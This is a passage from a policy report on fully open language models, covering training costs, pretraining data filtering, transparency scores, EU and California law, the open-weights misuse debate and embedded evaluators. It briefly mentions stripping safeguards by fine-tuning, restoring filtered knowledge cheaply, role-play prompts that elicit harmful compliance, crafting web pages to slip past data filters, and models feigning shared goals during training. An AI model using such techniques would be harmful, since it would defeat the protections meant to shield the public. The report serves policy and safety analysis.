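| 1 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 3,300 | $13,200 | $39,600 |
| 7 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 23,100 | $92,400 | $277,200 |
| 7 billion parameters, last 50 billion tokens only | 2,100 | $8,400 | $25,200 |
| 7 billion parameters, last 1 billion tokens only | 42 | $170 | $500 |

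The two published studies support the figure for a full run at 7 billion parameters. Tice and colleagues report about 20,000 H100-hours for each of their runs. O'Brien and colleagues calculated 15,632 H100-hours from their measured training speed, a total that excludes interruptions. They report a utilisation of 56 percent, but this includes computation that the chips repeated to save memory. By the rule of thumb, their utilisation was about 41 percent, close to Ai2's figure for Olmo 3.

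A whole project costs several times as much as one pair of training runs. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, enough for about 15 full runs at $2 an hour. Generating text, post-training and evaluation cost extra.

Olmicro makes small experiments even cheaper. Pretraining its smallest model takes about a day on eight B300 chips, or roughly $770 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, so a university group could afford ten repeats. The largest takes about a week on 128 chips, or about $86,000. For most groups, the best plan is to test a safety measure several times on the smallest models, then branch training from a late checkpoint of a larger one.

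### Do the results hold for larger models?

Small open models can't do most of the things that worry assessors, so experiments on them can't show that a safety measure prevents those things. A 7-billion-parameter model that struggles with ordinary exam questions, for example, will not carry out a long cyberattack or pretend to share its developers' goals during training. Tice and colleagues accept this limit and say they chose to train several weak models so they could compare more kinds of data. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the standard WMDP-Bio test, well short of the ability to help anyone build a weapon.

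For factual knowledge, there is fairly good evidence that results carry over. GRAM behaved consistently over a hundredfold range of model sizes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that this became more effective as models grew, though its largest models had only about 1.8 billion parameters. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models from scratch. This cut the models' advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third and preserved their useful abilities. Using only its word list, the *Deep Ignorance* filter cut the advantage over guessing by 42 percent on multiple-choice questions, although the two studies used different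 tests.

Evidence also suggests that filters can behave differently at scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text and concludes that filters that help with a small computing budget may do worse than no filter with a large one. The paper does not cover safety filters, but large developers are short of text and may be unwilling to lose 8 percent of their documents to a crude word list. A larger model may also learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses. No public experiment has tested this at the size of a frontier model.

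Less is known about how interventions on attitudes scale. The drop in refusals that Goodfire traced to preference data appeared in models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, which is encouraging for this kind of research. Tice and colleagues cite work suggesting that tendencies from pretraining become harder to change as models grow, but they have not measured how their own intervention scales. A method that works in one setting also may not work in another. Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, but a similar attempt in pretraining, using the false biology papers in *Deep Ignorance*, failed.

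Filtering's weakness against information in the prompt probably matters more for large models, because they are better at searching and at using what they find. A filter's success in a small model without tools may therefore overstate the protection it would give in a capable agent.

Researchers could test part of the objection directly by branching from a checkpoint of a much larger open model. For example, the largest K2-Horizon model has public checkpoints and as many active parameters as Marin 535B-A23B. At the speed and prices estimated for Marin's run, training on another 50 billion tokens would cost between $9,000 and $38,000, so a pair would cost less than $80,000, no more than a full pair at 7 billion parameters. The models would be far more capable. The experiment would need a large cluster for a short time. It could test added examples or late filtering, but not the removal of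 knowledge the model already has.

### Open models without a safety assessment

A public recipe makes these experiments possible, but it does not mean that anyone has run them. Marin published the data, code, logs and failed repairs of its 32-billion-parameter model. According to the model card, the model "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation", should be used with caution and is not intended for fully autonomous use. The card lists results on 19 benchmarks, none of which measures hazardous knowledge or willingness to help with harmful requests.

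This is common for a base model meant for research, and the card discloses it. But someone choosing a model could easily take such a detailed record as a sign that the developers had tested the model for hazards. Anyone with the weights could run the WMDP-Bio questions on Marin 32B at little cost, then search its public training data for the source of any hazardous knowledge they found. A fully open project could do the same before release and state on the model card which hazards it tested for and which it did not.

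## Oversight by outsiders and regulators

An outsider can search a fully open project's data, recompute part of its training or train a second model for comparison. Most people who rely on a model will do none of this and depend on others to check it. Several research groups help by scoring how much developers disclose.

### Scoring what developers disclose

The best-known score is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published since 2023. It gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which the company has disclosed enough. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover how the company made the model, such as its largest sources of licensed data or the computation used for experiments, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

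Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies, with an average of 40.69 points.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks on which it published results.

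The 2024 average was 58, and Wan and colleagues describe the change as a decline in transparency. Part of the decline comes from changes to the index. According to its website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several others. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and these four received between 14 and 32 points. Without them the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for about half of the fall. Other evidence of growing secrecy is harder to attribute to these changes. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent.

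The index covers large companies, so neither Ai2 nor Marin is among the 13. Percy Liang, one of the researchers behind the index, also helps lead Marin, so a different group would have to score that project. Among the five companies with open weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, so open weights don't guarantee a high score.

The European Open Source AI Index (2025) includes most well-known fully open models. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands rate each model on 14 criteria. Five cover the availability of data, weights and training code, and most of the others cover documentation, such as a peer-reviewed paper or a datasheet describing the dataset. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the index, compare openness to press freedom, which also has many components and comes in degrees.

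The European Open Source AI Index of 27 August 2026 lists YuLan-Mini first, a small model from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and OLMo. BLOOMZ is a version of the 2022 model BLOOM, so a high position does not mean that a model is up to date. None of the 14 criteria covers checkpoints, training logs or failed runs, and Marin is not on the list. A project that publishes ordinary web text cannot get full marks for licensing, because they require an approved open licence for every data source. Readers will learn more from the ratings of the components they need than from a model's position.

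*What Carries Forward?*, an audit from October 2026, scores individual releases on 24 pretraining-related indicators from the transparency index. It covers 41 entries from 17 model families. The open-weight entries averaged 5.2 points and the more open group averaged 16.1. Part of this gap arises because published data and code count towards both the grouping and the score. Both Marin entries scored 16, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 each scored 17, and Apertus scored 15.

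The audit also compared successive releases within each model family. In 24 comparisons, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek's first three entries scored 6 points each, but its latest scored 3. An unchanged total can hide losses. OLMo 3, for example, gained points for its information on web crawling, the subjects covered by its data and the type of chips, but lost points on the amount of computation, the computing provider and the models it depends on.

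A newer model loses a point when its documents do not meet the requirement and do not state that the older documents still apply, so a lost point does not mean that anyone withdrew information. The audit therefore recommends that developers list, with every release, which earlier descriptions remain valid. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* describes a similar rule for another score. That score counts only disclosures about the new release, but developers can declare which components are unchanged. A project could meet both requirements with a short table in its model card.

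Some developers disclose less, and users have also moved to models that disclose less. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. In 2025, open-weight models without such data for the first time overtook those that met the Open Source Initiative's definition.

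These are shares of downloads, so they do not show that developers published fewer datasets. People also download different kinds of models now. Before late 2022, the typical download was a small model for classifying or comparing text, with an average of 217 million parameters. The large generative models that replaced these small models cost more to train and carry greater legal risks, which gives developers more reason to keep their data private.

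### What the scores leave unchecked

People who score disclosure mostly read documents and seldom test whether they are true. *What Carries Forward?* reports that its audit did not inspect datasets, measure contamination or test reproducibility. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proposed the ratings, and two researchers checked them one after the other, so the first could have influenced the second.

NVIDIA's estimate of how much of Nemotron 3 Super's training data it released does not match the company's own token counts. An audit that checks only whether NVIDIA disclosed a figure would miss this mismatch and give the company full credit.

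Strict criteria can also make a project look less open than it is. None of the 41 entries received the point for giving outsiders access to the training data, although anyone can download the data behind several of them. None received the point for test overlap either, although Ai2 has described how it searched for benchmark questions. A developer can score zero because it published the information in an unexpected form or covered only some of the tests.

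A high disclosure score also reveals little about safety. Marin 32B earned 16 of 24 points without having had any safety evaluation.

### Whether outsiders find faults

Outsiders have found serious faults in training data. Supporters of open-source software often cite Linus's law, the idea that bugs become easy to find if enough people look, but training data are much harder to read than a program, and far fewer people have the skills and hardware to study them.

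Most documented cases of outside oversight concern data. *What Carries Forward?* cites a 2021 study of the web dataset C4 by Dodge and colleagues. They found that C4 contained text from unexpected sources and benchmark questions, and that its filtering had disproportionately removed text associated with minority identities. Kreutzer and colleagues later found poor-quality text and mislabelled languages in multilingual collections. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to more than 3,000 suspected images of child abuse in the image dataset LAION-5B, and outside experts confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION took the dataset down and published a cleaned version the following year.

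Goodfire found pairs in Ai2's preference dataset Dolci in which the preferred answer complies with a harmful request. This gives Ai2 specific examples to remove, but doesn't ensure that it will remove them. LAION's response is the best-documented correction among these cases, and it followed a discovery that no host could ignore.

Outsiders have also helped with training runs, but less often. For example, Luca Soldaini made a suggestion for Marin 32B, and outsiders worked on Snowball's post-training. These specialists could understand the record quickly. Marin also received contradictory advice when it posted the 32B model's loss curve, so its developers had to judge which comments to trust.

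Active outside scrutiny probably comes from a small group of specialists. Feuer describes only three substantial outside contributors to Snowball, Ai2's November 2026 list includes four outside studies, and Open-1B still seems to lack an outside audit. The true numbers are higher, since researchers can use open data without telling the developers.

Scrutiny by a few outsiders is still useful, because one researcher can find a fault that affects millions of users, but it is uneven. A popular dataset may attract several studies while nobody opens the files of a less popular one. Projects could publish a list of the components that outsiders have checked, with names, dates and results. Users could then see which parts nobody has examined, and funders could pay someone to examine them.

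### Inspecting a model and deciding about it

An outsider who finds a fault still needs someone to correct it, and the power to decide on changes depends on who runs the project. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), a policy paper, warns that adopting an open model does not by itself give a country the knowledge or ability to steer it, or to replace the components it depends on.

BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, shared decisions unusually widely. More than a thousand researchers joined about thirty working groups on subjects such as data, evaluation and ethics. They wrote an ethical charter and a licence that forbids certain uses, so people from many institutions helped decide what the model was for. But the public computing grant limited the size of the training run, and a much smaller engineering group carried it out. BigScience was a temporary workshop that ended in 2022, so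 no permanent group of participants remained to decide on later corrections.

Marin works more like an open-source software project. Anyone can open an issue, criticize a planned experiment or submit code, but the core team decides what to accept and how to use the donated chips. The outsiders who thought loss spikes would ruin the 32B run could leave a public warning but had no vote.

People who disagree with a fully open project can also take its data, code and checkpoints and continue on their own. They may be able to afford changes late in training, but repeating a run the size of Marin's would cost millions. The project's rules therefore matter more to most users than the theoretical right to start another one. Funders could require a project to publish who decides on data, training and release, and how quickly it must answer a report of a serious fault.

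### What European law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including developers based elsewhere. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP of training compute as an approximate lower limit for such models. Open-1B and the Olmicro models fall below it, while SmolLM3 and Snowball are slightly above. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but a project that invites the public to use its model can hardly rely on that exemption.

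| Duty | Free and open-source model | The same model if it has systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Excused | Required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Excused | Required |
| Policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs | Required | Required |
| Public summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Risk evaluation and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

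In the public summary, which follows a Commission template, developers must name large public datasets and the most important websites they crawled, and describe their licensed, user and synthetic data. A project with a complete manifest already has most of this information. The law does not require developers to publish the training text itself. According to guidance from the European Open Source AI Index, neither the Act nor the Open Source Initiative's definition requires developers to release raw data for a model to count as open.

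A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It need not publish the training data or code, so an open-weight model with a suitable licence gets the same exemption as a fully open one, though an interviewee in Stanford HAI's *Open Weight Models Aren't Enough* calls the release of weights alone merely "open distribution".

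Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) warned in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, before the Act took effect, that its special treatment of open systems created an urgent need to assess openness in practice. They were concerned about open-washing, in which a company opens one part of a system and advertises the whole as open. The Commission's guidelines reduce this problem by excluding licences limited to research or non-commercial use, but they add no reward for publishing data, the part of openness that causes developers the most legal trouble.

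The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The shares below come from the rule of thumb and leave out most of the compute beyond pretraining.

| Model | Total FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 11% |
| Largest K2-Horizon | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 23% |
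| Marin 535B-A23B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |
| Inkling (open-weight only) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 110% |

None of these fully open models reaches the threshold. Apertus 70B comes closest because it uses every parameter for every token. A run four times the size of Marin's would be about at the threshold. At the same prices, its chips would cost roughly $13 million to $54 million, which a government or a large foundation could afford.

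The developers of a model above the limit must notify the Commission. They may argue that their model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, but unless the Commission agrees, they must evaluate the model's risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Stating in a model card that nobody has tested the model would not be enough. Projects planning runs of this size should budget for these tests.

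The main changes to the Act in 2026 concern systems other than general-purpose models. The amendments that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk uses, according to The National Law Review. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can impose fines for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's training-data law

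California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, whether free or paid, if they were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The summary must cover a dozen points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the data were collected, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text.

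The law has no general exemption for open-source or non-profit developers. It also counts fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance as a substantial modification, so people who adapt an open model and offer it to the public may need their own summary. A fully open project can help them by writing a summary they can reuse and extend.

The summary California requires, like the European one, can be quite general. A reader learns which kinds of data a developer used, but cannot search the data for a test question or check that the list is complete. Even so, xAI sued at the end of 2025 to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. A fully open project has already given up that secrecy, so the law adds little work.

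### The misuse objection

Openness also helps people who want to do harm. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can hardly apply guardrails to released weights or monitor their use, and can never withdraw them. He calls misuse for cyberattacks and biological attacks his secondary concern. He expects that a capable model could help an attacker quickly produce a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while preparing a defence could take years.

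O'Brien and colleagues cite studies showing that further training can easily remove safeguards, and these studies support the technical part of this objection. A developer can publish a corrected model, but attackers can keep the old one. Full openness does not solve this, because the data and logs help people understand a released model but do not allow the developer to recall it.

Supporters of open models often reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what attackers could already do. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended monitoring open weights in the absence of evidence of concrete marginal risk, according to a newsletter from MINT Research (2026). Thinking Machines made a similar comparison for Inkling and concluded that the model did not materially increase risk over existing open-weight models, according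 to another newsletter from MINT Research (2026), although Inkling still complied with some harmful requests when they were phrased indirectly or as role-play.

The developer reached that conclusion itself. Also, if many developers use this comparison in turn and each release is slightly more capable than the last, each may seem to add little risk while the total rises considerably. A developer should therefore also compare its model with a fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with a search engine and no AI model.

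Another reply is that national bans do not stop attackers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that a model banned only in the United States would remain legal in China and available to anyone with bad intentions. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 letter from technology companies, adds that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign the letter.

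Amodei answered the letter three days later. He agreed that open weights increase access, competition and customers' control, and denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban them. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and action against industrial-scale distillation. Lambert, in Interconnects AI, argues that Anthropic's proposals would effectively ban nearly all Chinese open-weight models in the United States, because products built on them depend on continued improvement.

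Benjamin Recht replied to Amodei in *Open and Shut*. He considers it contradictory to accept open weights while trying to ban distillation, and says a ban on closed models would be easier to defend than one on open models. He argues that models should be open to everyone because companies built them from humanity's shared culture. He also fears a concentration of power at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Recht argues that a public alternative would be fairer, but he does not address the danger of an attacker using one. Amodei's tests would address that danger more directly, if someone other than the developers sets the standard. They would also leave room for fully open projects, since Amodei supports recent industry proposals that exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. The two men agree more than their tone suggests, as neither wants to ban open weights. Their clearest practical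 disagreement is over distillation, which matters to open projects that train on text from stronger models.

### What data and code add to the risk

The July exchange was mostly about weights. A fully open project publishes much more, and the risk depends on the component.

| Published material | How it could help an attacker | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | Very little, since most of it is already public | Remove private data and known hazardous material |
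| Text removed by a safety filter | Provides ready-made material for restoring the missing knowledge | Withhold the text and publish a description and hashes |
| Checkpoints saved before a safeguard | Provide a copy of the model without it | Test them separately and withhold them if necessary |
| Training code and recipe | Save experiments, but the attacker still needs a cluster | Assess whether they reveal a dangerous new method |
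| Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning | Could teach another model a skill such as hacking | Review sensitive tasks before release |
| Training logs and failed runs | Very little in most cases | Remove passwords and private addresses |

The weights are by far the most useful part of a release for an attacker with little money. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 percent of the chip time needed to train one of them. Publishing the full recipe therefore gives this attacker little extra help unless the release also includes dangerous text or tasks.

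The recipe is more useful to a government or company with a large cluster. Amodei's main concern is that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than American ones, and a frontier developer that published its complete method would help them do so. Current fully open projects use so much less compute than frontier developers that such a government would probably learn little from them. This could change if one of them discovered a much more efficient method.

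Publishing the data pipeline also carries a risk of poisoning, because someone who knows exactly how a filter works can write web pages that pass it and hope the next crawl collects them. But open data let defenders search for such pages, and a closed developer that relies on the same crawl may collect them too. Projects can limit the risk by publishing the filter for a finished dataset while keeping some checks for the next one private until it has been collected.

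A project that releases checkpoints during training should run safety tests at fixed points throughout the run, because a late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model. It should also decide in advance what test result would stop further publication.

### Evaluators inside the company

Frontier developers have offered outsiders another form of access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that evaluators from outside organizations work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to doing this without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

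| Question | Fully open release | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who can look? | Anyone with the skills and hardware | People the company admits |
| What can they see? | The published data, code, logs and models | Whatever the company grants, possibly including unreleased models and private data |
| When can they look? | After release, or during training at Marin | Before release and during internal use |
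| Who can verify their findings? | Anyone | Only others with the same access |
| Can attackers use the material? | Yes, and nobody can recall it | Not unless someone leaks or steals it |

For a dangerous model, embedded evaluators have clear advantages. They could examine it before its public release and see how the company's own staff use it, which someone studying a finished release cannot do. They could also read licensed books or users' conversations that the company has no right to publish. The company could allow all this without giving its recipe to competitors.

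The public would have to trust the evaluators, who depend on the company for access. If they report that a dataset contains no hazardous biology, an outside researcher cannot search it for something they missed. Evaluators therefore need the right to publish criticism without the company's approval, and protection against losing access for doing so. They should also be required to state what they asked to see but were not shown, and be paid from a source the company does not control.

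Regulators have a stronger position because they do not need the developer's permission. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and, in some circumstances, evaluate the model, including through access to its source code. It can appoint independent experts to do this work, but like embedded evaluators, they may have to keep much of what they see confidential.

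Hashes could make confidential audits easier to verify. During training, the company would publish a hash of every data file, log and checkpoint, revealing almost nothing about their contents. The evaluators would confirm that the files they examined match those hashes. A court or a second group of evaluators could later check that the company had shown everyone the same files. Someone would still have to rerun the training to establish that those files produced the model, and that is practical only if the company used arithmetic that others can repeat exactly.

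Fully open projects could use the same arrangement for the few files they withhold, such as the filtered dataset from *Deep Ignorance*. A trusted group could inspect those files and publish its findings, while everyone else studies the rest.
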